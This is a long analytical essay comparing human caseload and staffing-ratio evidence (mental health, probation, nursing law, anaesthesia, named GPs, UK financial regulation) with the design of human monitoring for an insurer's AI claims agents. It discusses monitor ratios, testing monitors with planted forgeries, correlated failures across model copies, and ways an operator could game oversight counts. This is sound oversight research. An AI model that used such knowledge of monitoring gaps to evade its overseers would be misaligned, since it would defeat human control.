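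The most favourable figures come from studies that didn't assign patients at random. *Mental health rehabilitation models for people with complex psychosis*, a review, describes a Spanish study in which 17.4% of patients with intensive case management went into hospital over ten years, compared with 46.5% of the comparison group. But more of the intensive group received long-acting injected medication, which may explain part of the gap. In a Korean study, average time in hospital fell from 1.47 days a month before the programme to 0.26 afterwards. People often join such programmes after a bad period, so some of them would have improved anyway. Still, these studies followed ordinary services for longer than most trials do, and they are a reason not to treat UK700 as conclusive.

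### Teams and individual workers

In research on homelessness, Ponka and colleagues give ACT and intensive case management the same average caseload of 15, so any difference between them would have to come from something other than the ratio. They report a significant benefit for housing in five of the seven ACT trials that measured it and in seven of the 14 trials of intensive case management, though their summary of results qualifies several entries. With so few trials, chance could easily produce that gap. They also found ACT cost-effective compared with standard case management, for which they give an average caseload of 35.

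Weightman, Kelson and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of case management in homelessness per components*, drew on 64 studies of effectiveness. Case management of any kind reduced homelessness more than usual services did. Assertive community treatment (ACT) ranked above intensive case management, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. They found no evidence that an individual case manager did better than a team, and programmes with no dedicated case manager may have done better than those with a named one. They didn't have enough evidence to tell whether more frequent contact helped. Case management of any kind made no difference to people's mental health.

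These results give cautious support to a team approach. A team can cover nights and holidays without handing clients to strangers, which is a good reason to prefer one even if outcomes are equal. It also takes more staff time than you would expect from its timetable, because every worker has to know about every client. If ten workers share 150 clients and meet for 45 minutes each morning, the meeting uses 7.5 hours of staff time, about one person's working day, and allows 18 seconds for each client.

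### Probation officers

Probation and parole officers supervise people who are serving a sentence in the community or have left prison early. They support these people and enforce the conditions of their release. About five million people in the United States were under such supervision in 2020, according to *Tapping Into Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article by the National Institute of Justice, the US justice department's research agency.

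The National Institute of Justice reports evidence that larger caseloads can increase reoffending but that smaller ones may not automatically reduce it. An officer with far too many clients may miss appointments and warnings, so adding more does harm. A smaller caseload gives an officer who already manages the basics some spare hours, and the effect depends on how she uses them. According to the agency, officers reduce reoffending when they have time to find out what triggers a particular person's offending and address it. The agency was promoting software that would direct officers to the people at greatest risk, so it had a reason to play down hiring as a remedy. However, UK700 and the Cochrane review point the same way, and neither was part of an effort to promote software.

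Counting failures is harder in probation than in hospital care because a more attentive officer finds more of them. Suppose a client breaks a curfew or misses a drug test once a month. An officer who checks one week in four will probably record about a quarter of these breaches, and one who checks every week will record nearly all. If breaches can lead to jail, smaller caseloads may produce more jail terms even when clients behave as before. Smaller caseloads may also prevent crimes by catching trouble early. A count of recorded breaches can't separate increased detection from crime prevention, so an evaluation has to measure new crimes separately.

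The insurer would have the same problem. If its agents make 20 wrong payments a week, a monitor who reviews 10% of payments can find about two of them, and one who reviews 20% can find about four. After the insurer hired more staff, a manager who looked only at the number of recorded errors might conclude that the agents had become worse.

Case managers who work with offenders seem better at keeping people in programmes than at changing their behaviour. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Case Management for Substance Use Disorders*, Vanderplasschen, Rapp and colleagues (2019) pooled trials for people with drug or alcohol problems, four of which took place in probation or parole. The effect on outcomes such as entering and staying in treatment was 0.33 standard deviations, where 0.2 usually counts as small. The effect on drug use, health, legal trouble and other aspects of a person's life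 was 0.06, too small to distinguish from zero. They found no significant difference between the models of case management.

ACT teams for offenders with mental illness have had mixed results. Armijo and colleagues describe a trial for people whose cases went through a mental health court. Quality of life and drug use improved, but ACT didn't significantly reduce criminal behaviour. In another trial, a version of ACT designed for offenders led to fewer imprisonments and fewer days in hospital over two years. Community treatment cost more, but savings on imprisonment offset part of the increase.

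Some departments vary caseloads by risk. The Los Angeles County Probation Department describes caseloads that average 20 for clients at very high risk of reoffending, with frequent home visits and electronic monitoring. One officer with support staff manages about 1,000 very low-risk clients, who check in once a month at an automated kiosk. People who have committed sexual or violent offences can't join this low-risk group. An officer who works 140 hours a month has seven hours for each very high-risk client, but only a little over eight minutes for each very low-risk client, not counting the support staff's time. An average ratio for the whole department isn't meaningful, because the department has decided to give most of its attention to a few people.

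### What a monitor could do with more time

Evidence from both professions suggests that a smaller caseload helps most when the cases are risky and the worker has an effective way to use the extra time. OPUS probably met both conditions, while COAST's patients may have been too stable to benefit. The main result that doesn't fit this pattern well is the trial with the heaviest users of hospital beds, unless its workers had little to offer such ill patients.

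For the insurer, this means hiring a second night monitor, which changes the on-duty ratio from 1:40 to 1:20, may achieve little if both monitors read invoices the way the first one did. Suppose one invoice in 100 is forged. A monitor who spends 5 minutes reading each invoice spots only one forgery in ten, because most forgeries look genuine. She catches one about every 83 hours, and two monitors working this way catch one about every 42 hours. If a single monitor instead phones the garage about each invoice, taking 10 minutes, and spots eight forgeries in ten, she catches one about every 21 hours. In this example, changing the method helps more than doubling the staff, although the monitor would have to wait until the garages opened.

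The monitor also needs a rule for dividing her time, since the case workers at St George's didn't give extra time to the most disabled patients on their own. If she spreads an eight-hour shift evenly over the insurer's 1,000 open claims, each gets 29 seconds. If 50 of the claims involve large payments to new bank accounts, she could spend six hours on those, or about seven minutes each, and use the other two hours to review a random 40 of the remaining 950 for three minutes each. As in Los Angeles, this depends on sorting the cases correctly. A forger who learns the threshold for a large payment will keep his invoices just below it, and the random sample is partly meant to reveal this.

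Close supervision need not be permanent. *Patterns of Service Use in Intensive Case Management* reports on 471 patients in Lausanne, Switzerland, over six years. About 58% made light use of services or needed intensive help only for a limited period around a crisis, and 4.9% stayed in intensive case management continuously. When OPUS extended treatment beyond two years, it raised its caseload from 12 patients per worker to 15 because more of them were expected to be in remission.

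The insurer could likewise assign one monitor to every ten agents for the first month, then gradually give each monitor more agents. It would have to return to ten whenever the developer updated the model or a manager changed the instructions, because a good record before the change may not carry over. OPUS's early gains were lost by the fifth year, which also suggests that the insurer should not stop monitoring altogether.

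ACT's shared caseload is harder to copy. The insurer's five monitors share every claim, as an ACT team shares its clients, but they can't know each claim as well as the team knows each client. A 15-minute handover allows less than one second for each of the 1,000 claims, so they can discuss only the exceptions, and a claim that nobody has flagged will pass from shift to shift without anyone thinking about it. A daily meeting would still let them compare unusual cases and notice, for example, that three of them had each queried an invoice from the same garage.

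### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

Small caseloads make sense for patients partly because patients are different people. Suppose each patient has a 5% chance of a crisis in any week, independent of the others. A worker with 35 patients would have three or more crises in about one week in four. With 12 patients, that would happen in about one week a year.

The insurer's 40 agents are copies of one model, so their failures aren't independent. Reducing each monitor's share from 40 agents to ten doesn't change the chance of a shared failure, and when one happens, all ten of a monitor's agents fail at once. The insurer would get more protection from running two different models, or from a responder who can correct the instruction that all the copies share. A case manager can't fix many cases at once like this, because finding the right medication for one patient helps only that patient.

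AI agents also act much faster than a client's condition usually changes. A relapse often builds up over days or weeks, so a worker who visits every nine days has some chance of seeing the early signs. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour takes 21,600 in nine days. A monitor who checked on it only as often as a worker makes home visits could not keep up, however small her caseload. The evidence about caseloads also doesn't cover the fixed limits and automatic checks that have to act between her reviews.

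However, the insurer can stop an agent while somebody investigates and restore an earlier version of its software, whereas a case manager can't pause an illness overnight. The insurer may therefore need fewer people at night, if customers can wait a few hours for their money. Restoring the software doesn't recover payments already sent, so this option is most useful when the agent stops before it pays.

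A patient can also refuse supervision. Gowda and Isaac report criticism that ACT is coercive and compromises people's autonomy, and a worker who visits too often may drive a client away. The insurer doesn't run that risk when it monitors its agents more closely. But it also can't expect one of the clearer benefits of small caseloads, keeping patients in contact, because its agents don't miss appointments. Its smaller ratio therefore has to be justified entirely by the errors that monitors catch and correct.

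The insurer can plant forged invoices to test whether monitors catch more of them when they oversee fewer agents. This is far easier than the UK700 trial, whose researchers had to follow each patient for two years and could not give any patient both kinds of care at once. The insurer can show copies of the same claim to a monitor with 20 agents and a monitor with 40. If the true catch rates were 80% and 60%, about 80 forgeries for each group of monitors would usually be enough to detect the difference, and the insurer could run the test in a few weeks.

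## What happens when a staffing ratio is fixed by law?

Unlike the insurer, a hospital in California can't choose its own staffing ratio. A nurse on a general ward may have no more than five patients at once, and the state fines hospitals that exceed the limit. How well such a limit works depends on who counts as a nurse, what counts as a patient, and whether anyone checks.

### How California counts nurses and patients

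California passed its law in 1999 and applied the ratios to general hospitals from 2004. The regulation, *R-37-01* (2003), sets a separate limit for each type of care. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care, four in an emergency department, and one if that patient has critical injuries. The limit on general medical and surgical wards was six at first and fell to five in 2005.

"Nurse" includes licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses and may make up as many as half of the nurses on a ward. A nurse counts toward the ratio only while she is caring for patients directly. A manager who spends the morning on paperwork doesn't count, though she may take over from a colleague at lunch. The emergency department's triage nurse, who assesses new arrivals, never counts, because she has to be free when the next patient comes in.

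A patient counts towards the limit of the nurse responsible for her care. Another nurse can help with a specific, brief task without the patient counting towards that nurse's own limit. After a birth, the mother and baby count as one case, and a nurse may have up to four such pairs, but no more than eight people in total if there are twins. The limit depends on the type of care, so a hospital can't avoid it by renaming a ward.

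The limit applies at every moment, so a ward with 30 patients needs six nurses at three in the morning as well as at noon. If the law let hospitals average over the day, the ward could have nine nurses by day and three at night, and each night nurse would have ten patients. California does allow something like this in nursing homes, which must give each resident 3.5 hours of direct care a day, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 19-16* (2019). A home with 100 residents could provide 300 of its 350 hours during the day and evening. The other 50 would be enough for about six people on an eight-hour night shift, or one for every 16 residents.

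### Inspections and fines

State inspectors check hospital staffing ratios on unannounced visits. The fine is $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 23-27* (2023), a letter to hospitals. At that time, all the violations found in one inspection counted as one. According to the department's *AFL 26-04* (2026), each day has counted separately since January 2026, so a night shift that breaks the limit both before and after midnight counts as two violations.

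Fining the hospital for each day of a violation matters more than the size of the fine. Suppose a hospital saves $1,000 a day by leaving one nursing post empty, and inspectors can show from its records that it did so for 30 days. Under the old rule, it would save $30,000 and pay a single fine of $15,000. Under the new rule, it would pay $15,000 for the first day and $30,000 for each of the other 29, a total of $885,000.

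A hospital avoids the fine if it can prove that the shortage was unpredictable and outside its control, that it acted promptly, and that it had used up its on-call list. Seasonal flu normally doesn't excuse a shortage. Since 2026 the list must consist of nurses scheduled to be on call or to cover gaps across wards, so phoning nurses on their day off isn't enough. In effect, hospitals have to pay in advance for spare staff that a plan based on average demand would leave out.

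Inspectors still have to find violations. Hospitals had no specific duty to report that they were over the limit, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022). But they must record which nurse had which patient on every shift and keep the records for at least a year. The nurses' union SEIU 121RN claims in *Did you know that California law sets nurse to patient ratio requirements* (2018) that many hospitals routinely break the limit during meals and breaks. The union has an interest in the claim, but an inspector who visited at another time would miss any such violations.

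South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but only 63% of the country's secondary and tertiary hospitals complied in 2013, according to *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality*.

### Fewer patients per nurse in Queensland

California's limits covered all its general hospitals, so the state had no similar hospitals without limits for comparison. Queensland, Australia, introduced ratios in only 27 public hospitals in July 2016. Medical and surgical wards in those hospitals must average at least one nurse for every four patients during the day and evening, and one for every seven at night.

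*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality, readmissions* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but had no legal ratio. It used records of 231,902 patients from before the change and 257,253 from two years after it, along with a survey asking nurses how many patients they had.

Staffing improved, mostly in the hospitals with ratios. Of the 36 hospitals with reliable figures, 30 had more than 4.5 patients per nurse beforehand and 21 did afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals with ratios (margin of error 5% to 16%). They rose by 7% in the comparison hospitals, though that rise could be due to chance. Readmissions rose only in the comparison hospitals, and patients' stays shortened more in the hospitals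 with ratios.

*RN4CAST Australia*, a set of slides by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021), estimates that the ratios avoided 145 deaths, 255 readmissions and 29,222 hospital days, or about one death for every 1,100 patients treated in the hospitals with ratios in 2018. The money saved on readmissions and shorter stays came to more than twice the cost of the extra nurses. The return was much better than in the British UK700 trial, where smaller caseloads for case managers saved almost nothing. Ward nurses may have had a clearer use for the extra time. Before the change, nearly one in three told the researchers that there weren't enough staff to notice early signs that a patient was getting worse.

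### Whether the nurses made the difference

Most earlier research compared hospitals at a single point in time. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a 2014 review of 35 studies, almost all of this kind. The review found strong evidence that hospitals with fewer nurses had more deaths and falls. But a hospital that can afford more nurses can probably also afford better equipment and more doctors, and any of these might explain its lower death rate.

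The Queensland study partly answers this objection by following the same hospitals over time. Before the change, each extra patient per nurse was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of death in hospital. When McHugh and colleagues looked at changes in staffing instead, one fewer patient per nurse was associated with a 7% fall in the odds of death. The two measures aren't identical and the margins of error are wide, but some of the first figure probably reflects other differences between hospitals.

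The 7% figure also suggests that the nurses may not account for the whole improvement. For staffing alone to cut the odds of death by 11%, each nurse would need about 1.6 fewer patients, a large change from a starting point of around five. The state chose which hospitals would have ratios and may have improved those hospitals in other ways. Only 32% of nurses answered the first survey and 27% the second, and some hospitals had too few answers for a reliable staffing figure. Queensland Health, which introduced the ratios, helped fund the study, though the researchers take sole responsibility for the findings.

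It is still reasonable to conclude that extra nurses saved lives in Queensland. The study can't show whether a legal limit was necessary, since the same hospitals might have done as well with funding for more nurses and no law.

### One anaesthesiologist and several operations

In many American operating theatres, a physician anaesthesiologist oversees the anaesthesia for several operations at once, while a nurse anaesthetist or another qualified person stays with each patient. This is the closest match to one expert supervising several AI agents among the legal ratios with measured results.

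Medicare pays for this "medical direction" of up to four operations at a time. Under the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, the physician must perform specific tasks for each patient and can't qualify just by being in the building. The tasks include examining the patient beforehand, prescribing the anaesthesia plan and taking part in the most demanding stages.

Directing more than four operations at once isn't illegal. The nurse anaesthetists' association, AANA, stresses in *"Physician Supervision" and "Medical Direction" Made Simple* that the limit is a payment rule, not a standard of quality. The association wants its members to be able to work without physicians, but its description of the rule is fair. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a physician receives 50% of what she would earn for doing the anaesthesia by herself for each operation she directs. If the fees are equal,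 directing two operations pays the same as doing the anaesthesia for one, and directing four pays twice as much, which gives her a reason to work at the limit.

In *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022), Michael Burns (not the Burns of the UK700 trial) and colleagues tested whether the number of operations an anaesthesiologist covers at once matters. They used records of 578,815 adults who had major surgery other than heart surgery at 23 hospitals between 2010 and 2017. They used anaesthesiologists' sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations each was covering on average during each patient's surgery. They then matched patients so that the groups they compared were similar in health, type of operation and hospital.

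| Operations covered at once, on average | Patients | Deaths within 30 days or major complications |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

The remaining 48,555 patients had an anaesthesiologist who was covering no other operation. The second row shows one more death or serious complication per 526 patients than the first, and the third shows one more per 200 than the second, so the risk seems to rise faster as the physician approaches the limit.

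Matching can't remove differences missing from the records, and the combined figure doesn't show how many of these patients died. One of the researchers, Sachin Kheterpal, acknowledges in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist's workload* that others need to replicate the result. But if hospitals tend to give their busiest anaesthesiologists the simpler cases, the true effect could be larger than the study found.

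Every patient in the table, including those with the worst results, had an anaesthesiologist who averaged no more than four cases at once, which is Medicare's limit. A legal maximum is therefore poor evidence that a workload is safe. The insurer should be especially careful about adopting this limit, because a claims agent has no nurse anaesthetist beside it to call for help.

### Meeting a new number in a hurry

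California's stand-alone psychiatric hospitals had no numerical limit on patients per nurse until 1 June 2026. Each licensed nurse may now have up to six adult patients or five under 18, according to the California Department of Public Health's *AFL 26-17* (2026). Psychiatric technicians count as licensed nurses, and together with vocational nurses they may fill up to half of a unit's nursing posts. De Marco (2026) reports in *San Diego psychiatric hospitals have more time to meet new state staffing* that the nurses' union wanted only registered nurses to count.

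California had planned to start the ratios in January but delayed after hospitals warned that more than 800 beds would close. Hospitals hired over 1,000 nurses in preparation, according to Watkins and Stone's *California Enacts Mandatory Nurse-to-Patient Staffing Ratios for Acute Psychiatric Hospitals* (2026). By August just under 70 beds had closed and the hospital association knew of no unit that had reopened, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California's psych nurse ratio fallout prompts a new state inspection unit*. The delay presumably prevented some closures, so the hospitals' warning wasn't necessarily exaggerated. The losses were uneven, with Contra Costa County losing 29% of its psychiatric beds.

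Some hospitals paid for the nurses by cutting other staff. *Rebids, resignations and reshuffling*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports that a nurse at John Muir, a hospital in Contra Costa, said her unit had gone from three mental health counsellors to one. The remaining counsellor spends the whole shift checking where patients are. Elsewhere, nurses now do laundry and take patients to meals. Hospital managers blame the cost of the ratio, while the nurses' union says the rule doesn't require these cuts. Both can be right, because the rule fixes only the number of nurses, so a hospital can cut other staff and still meet the ratio with fewer people watching the patients than before.

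Staff experience can also fall. Many of the new nurses are recent graduates, and a manager at another hospital company complained that there were too few experienced nurses to train them. John Muir extended on-unit training for new night staff from one week to three.

The sharpest dispute is about nights and breaks. The hospital association wants a limit of 12 patients per nurse overnight, when most patients are asleep. The union says patients at risk of suicide need watching at all hours. Because the legal limit applies at all times, hospitals also need nurses to cover breaks. A John Muir manager calculates that three nurses who only cover breaks could otherwise have allowed 18 more admissions. She is right that break cover reduces admissions, but without it a nurse would have 12 patients whenever a colleague went to lunch.

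A hospital that is short of nurses can close beds, but a child-welfare agency can't turn away a child in danger. US courts have nonetheless imposed caseload limits on some of these agencies after lawsuits over the treatment of children in foster care. Suppose an agency is responsible for 1,500 children and has 100 caseworkers, each limited to 15 children. If 20 workers leave, the other 80 have almost 19 children each, and the agency stays in breach until it has hired and trained replacements. The heavier caseload may drive more workers out. Ordering the agency to obey the limit doesn't fill its vacancies, and a fine would use up money it needs for wages.

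### Staffing by measured workload

A fixed ratio does not change with how much care each patient needs. Suppose a ward has ten patients. If they are stable and need three hours of nursing a day each, the ward needs 30 hours, or an average of 1.25 nurses on duty. If they are very ill and need nine hours each, it needs an average of 3.75 nurses. A limit of five patients per nurse requires two nurses in both cases.

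Under workload-based staffing, a hospital estimates each patient's needs and adds them up. California requires this on top of its ratios. A registered nurse assesses each patient, and the hospital must add staff above the legal minimum when patients are sicker or their care is more complex. For every shift, it must also record the gap between the staff it needed and the staff it had. Queensland likewise kept its existing workload tool when it introduced ratios.

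A hospital can measure how much nursing its patients need and still have too few nurses. In eight public hospitals in Catalonia, patients needed an average of 4.5 hours of nursing a day and nurses were available for 2.6, according to *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*. Patients who had more than 90% of the nursing they needed were 59% less likely to die than the rest. Nursing alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference in deaths. Very ill patients need more hours, so they are more likely to fall below 90%, and they are also more likely to die however many nurses there are.

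The estimates are also easy to manipulate. The California Nurses Association (2025) claims that general hospitals often adjust them to fit the budget. The union is campaigning for fixed ratios, but the risk is real. If a manager on the ward of very ill patients decides that they need seven hours each instead of nine, the plan has 20 fewer hours of nursing a day. An inspector would need clinical knowledge to challenge that decision, whereas anyone can check a fixed ratio by counting nurses and patients.

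The best argument for a fixed ratio is that it limits how far a hospital can cut nurses when money is short. California combines the ratio with a workload estimate, which is supposed to add nurses when patients are sicker. This fails if hospitals treat the legal minimum as the normal level, which is tempting when inspectors can prove a breach of the ratio far more easily than a dishonest estimate.

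### Applying the legal tests to 40 agents

Suppose a regulator limited each of the insurer's monitors to 20 agents at all times. The insurer would need two monitors on duty instead of one, and about ten on the payroll instead of five. Or it could merge its 40 agents into 20 and give each 50 open claims instead of 25. One monitor would then be enough, but she would still oversee the same 1,000 claims. Nurse staffing ratios avoid this problem because they count patients, who can't be combined.

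An inspector could count something other than copies, but the insurer could reduce most counts without improving oversight.

| Unit | How an inspector could check it | How the insurer could reduce the count |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | The insurer's own system logs | Give each copy more claims |
| Alert sent to a monitor | The monitor's queue | Make the monitoring software less sensitive |
| Open claim | Claim numbers, compared with customers' letters | Close claims early and reopen them |
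| Payment that no person approved | Bank records | Have someone approve payments without reading them |

Open claims are probably the best unit for a monitor's ratio. A customer will complain if the insurer closes a claim too soon, and the number of open claims doesn't depend on how engineers arrange the software. With a limit of 200 open claims per monitor, the insurer would need five monitors on duty and about 25 on the payroll. But the limit would count a claim for a dented bumper the same as a disputed flood claim, so the regulator would need to set separate limits for different kinds of claim, as California does for different hospital wards, or add a workload estimate.

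The rule would also have to define the system by what it can do. If it applied only to "AI agents", the insurer could avoid it by calling its software a "payment assistant". A definition that covered any software able to pay a claim without a person's approval would prevent this. California's limits similarly apply regardless of what a hospital calls the ward.

A staffing law must also carefully define who counts as a monitor. Under California's model, a claims manager in a meeting wouldn't count, and neither would a responder repairing a fault. Inspectors would also need to compare rosters, since one name can appear on several. Before California tightened its hospice rules, the state auditor found one person listed as the administrator of 27 agencies at once, according to the National Law Review's *California Adopts Sweeping Emergency Regulations for Hospice Providers*.

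A limit that applied at all times would be cheaper for the insurer than for a hospital, because the insurer can pause payments whenever a monitor goes to lunch or calls in sick.

Even an accurate count of monitors wouldn't show whether they catch anything. The insurer could add four trainees to its night monitor and pay for them by dismissing the two fraud specialists who could recognize forged invoices. It would pass a ratio inspection but probably pay more forged claims. Planting forged claims as a test would reveal this, but the inspector would have to write them, because the insurer could choose forgeries that anyone would notice.

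## Does naming one accountable person improve results, or only supply someone to blame?

Even if a staffing law made the insurer keep five monitors on duty, each might leave a strange run of payments for another to report. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In a 1968 experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané, students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help while it was happening, compared with 31% of those who thought four other people could also hear.

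Naming one accountable owner is supposed to prevent this. England has tried something similar with doctors, and the UK's financial regulators with executives.

### The case for a name

Naming one accountable person tells others whom to contact. Before the July attack, OpenAI's responders had linked the agents' message board to a test, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't learn of the link. If one person had been responsible for the test, the responders would have known whom to tell, although that person might have let the test run, as the responders did.

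Naming one person also gives that person a reason to check the system before anyone calls about a problem. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes gave bad advice. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer mistakes from trusting the aid. But in an earlier study by the same group, telling professional pilots that they were accountable made no difference, although pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often. So an organisation can assign accountability without changing how carefully anyone checks.

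People who sell or advise on AI often recommend a named owner. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make says of an AI workflow, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." She wants the owner to have the power to change or suspend it. Donna Wilczek of Basware, which makes invoicing software, would hold the executive who approved an agent's role responsible for that design, and an employee who reviews one odd case responsible only for the decision the employee could actually make.

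In *AI Governance Is Becoming a Named Accountability*, Noon (2026) reports that, when advising UK boards, he often finds an AI policy but nobody who can say without checking who answers for a particular system. He adds that after a failure, investigators look for whoever raised the risk, reviewed the output and signed it off. If an organisation names nobody in advance, investigators may therefore still single someone out, when it is too late for that person to prevent the failure. This is a good argument for deciding early, but neither Noon nor the people ITPro interviewed offer measurements of whether a named owner reduces errors.

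### England's named doctors

In England, patients register with a general practice and may see any of its general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). From April 2014, the national contract required every practice to offer patients aged 75 or over a named accountable GP. The named GP was to provide continuity of care and be accountable for coordinating the patient's health and social care (Lloyd and Steventon, 2016, *Effect of Named, Accountable GPs on Continuity of Care*). Practices had to tell each patient who their named GP was, and usually did so by letter.

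The policy began everywhere at once, so researchers had no practices without it for comparison. The Health Foundation, the charity where they worked, explains that they used the age limit instead, with a method called regression discontinuity. People just under and just over 75 have much the same health, so a sudden change in their care at that age probably comes from the rule.

Barker, Lloyd and Steventon, in *Effect of a national requirement to introduce named accountable general practitioners*, applied it to the records of 255,469 patients aged 65 to 85 at 200 practices. The share of patients with a named GP jumped from 3.5% just below 75 to 79.8% just above. Because the rule didn't change every patient's status, they had to scale up the change they saw at the threshold:

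effect of a named GP = change in the outcome at 75 / change in the share with a named GP at 75

For example, if the average number of GP contacts fell by 0.084 at the threshold, dividing by 0.762 would give a fall of 0.11 for the patients who got a named GP because of the rule.

| Outcome over nine months | Estimated effect | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contacts with the GP the patient saw most | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.02 |
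| Contacts with GPs per patient | −0.11 | −0.31 to 0.09 |
| Cholesterol tests per patient | −0.05 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The first row measures continuity. A patient who sees the same doctor for three of five contacts scores 0.6. Naming a doctor didn't change the average score. Referrals to specialists, blood pressure tests and diabetes tests didn't change significantly either. Cholesterol tests fell, but a similar drop had appeared at age 75 the year before, when the policy didn't exist.

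A Department of Health spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that nine months was too short for the benefits to appear. The study also left out the patients at highest risk of emergency admission, because another scheme gave them a named GP at any age. The records didn't identify each patient's named GP, so Barker and colleagues could measure whether patients kept seeing the same GP but not whether that GP was the named one.

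*The impact of a named GP scheme on continuity of care* (Tammes, Payne and colleagues, 2019) allowed more time, comparing the two years before April 2014 with the two years after in a random sample of 27,500 patients at 139 practices. Of these, 9,682 were 75 or over throughout and 12,115 were under 75 throughout. On an index where 1 means a patient always sees the same doctor, continuity fell from 0.434 to 0.403 in the older group and from 0.422 to 0.397 in the younger one. The difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

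The scheme was also meant to keep older people out of hospital, but the share of the older group with at least one emergency admission rose from 19.9% to 26.2%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their odds of admission rose 19% more than the younger group's (margin of error 7% to 33%).

Tammes and colleagues can't identify the cause, so their study doesn't show that named doctors put people in hospital. Continuity fell about equally in both groups. Everyone was also two years older in the second period, and the risk of an emergency probably rises faster at 80 than at 70. From April 2015, practices had to name a GP for patients of all ages, so many of the younger group may have had one for part of the second period, which would make any benefit harder to see.

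The policy may have failed because it changed so little. Until 2004, patients had registered with an individual doctor, and most practices' computers still linked each patient to one. According to Tammes and colleagues, the main change was that practices now told patients their doctor's name. Practices didn't have to ask which doctor a patient preferred, and the contract didn't require them to change how they booked appointments. The standard letter told patients they didn't need to do anything. Naming a GP in a letter also didn't make her easier to see if she worked part-time and had no free appointments.

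The insurer would repeat this mistake if it registered its head of claims as the agents' owner but kept sending the agents' alerts to a shared mailbox. The GP studies give no reason to expect that registration alone would improve results. They are weaker evidence about an owner who can change or stop a system, because the named GPs gained no new powers and neither study measured whether they felt more accountable.

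### Care coordinators and Scotland's named person

From 1991, the Care Programme Approach required mental health services in England to assess patients' needs, write a care plan, review it regularly and appoint a key worker, later called a care coordinator, to coordinate the work. A patient's family then knew who to call. But the coordinator could usually only ask for a hospital bed or a flat, because other people decided who got one.

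A 2016 study by Alan Simpson and colleagues examined recovery-focused care planning in six services in England and Wales. Patients valued a good relationship with their coordinator but rarely looked at their care plans, which many staff saw as a burden.

NHS England, which runs the health service, set out a replacement in a 2019 framework and a further statement in 2021. It wanted less paperwork, less inequality between patients who were on the programme and those who weren't, and less reliance on individual coordinators. Each patient still has a named key worker, but a team of different professionals shares the work of assessing and treating them.

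Under a law passed in 2014, Scotland planned to give every child a named person, usually a health visitor until the child started school and a senior teacher afterwards. The named person would have advised families and could have shared concerns about a child with other services. Supporters hoped that warnings scattered among doctors, teachers and the police would reach one person who could see the pattern. Opponents objected to state involvement in families who hadn't asked for it.

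In 2016, the UK Supreme Court accepted that the scheme's aim was legitimate but ruled that its information-sharing provisions breached the right to private and family life, because the law didn't make clear enough what officials could share and didn't protect families well enough against misuse. The Scottish government spent three years looking for workable rules, then abandoned the compulsory scheme in 2019. It never took effect as a national duty, so nobody knows whether it would have protected children.

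The Scottish case is still useful because the plan depended on the named person receiving other people's warnings. The insurer's owner also depends on warnings from others. If privacy rules or a contract with the developer prevent her from reading the agents' records, she can't see what she answers for. The plan also raises a caseload problem, because a head teacher who was the named person for 300 pupils would have answered for all of them, although most would have needed nothing from her.

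### Executives who answer for their part of the business

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The UK responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and to insurers since December 2018. It is part of a wider set of rules the industry calls the SMCR.

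Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists for the regulator the parts of the business she answers for. The firm also keeps a map of how these statements fit together, which should reveal any area that nobody owns.

The manager must take the steps a person in her position could reasonably take to prevent her part of the business from breaking the rules. To penalise her under this duty of responsibility, the regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that she was responsible for the area concerned, and that she didn't take those steps. An early version of the law would have made managers prove their innocence, but Parliament dropped that requirement before regulators could use it. If the regulator proves its case, it can fine her, criticise her publicly or ban her from the industry.

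The evidence that this changes behaviour is encouraging but weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, evaluated the regime in 2020, and about 95% of surveyed firms said it improved individual behaviour. But firms have good reason to tell their supervisor that its rules work. The regime also started on the same day for all banks, so there was no comparison group, and no age limit to create one as there was with the named GPs.

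Published penalties have been rare. In the first large case, in 2018, the chief executive of Barclays was penalised for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter, which was his own conduct rather than a failure to supervise.

The case of another bank, TSB, is much closer to the insurer's situation. In April 2018, TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers couldn't use them properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure the assurance was sound. An insurer that rents its model from an outside developer could easily make the same mistake.

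The fine came five years after the failure. There may be so few cases because managers now take more care, or because investigators struggle to prove what counted as reasonable at the time. We can't tell which from the number of fines.

### How the regime applies to AI agents

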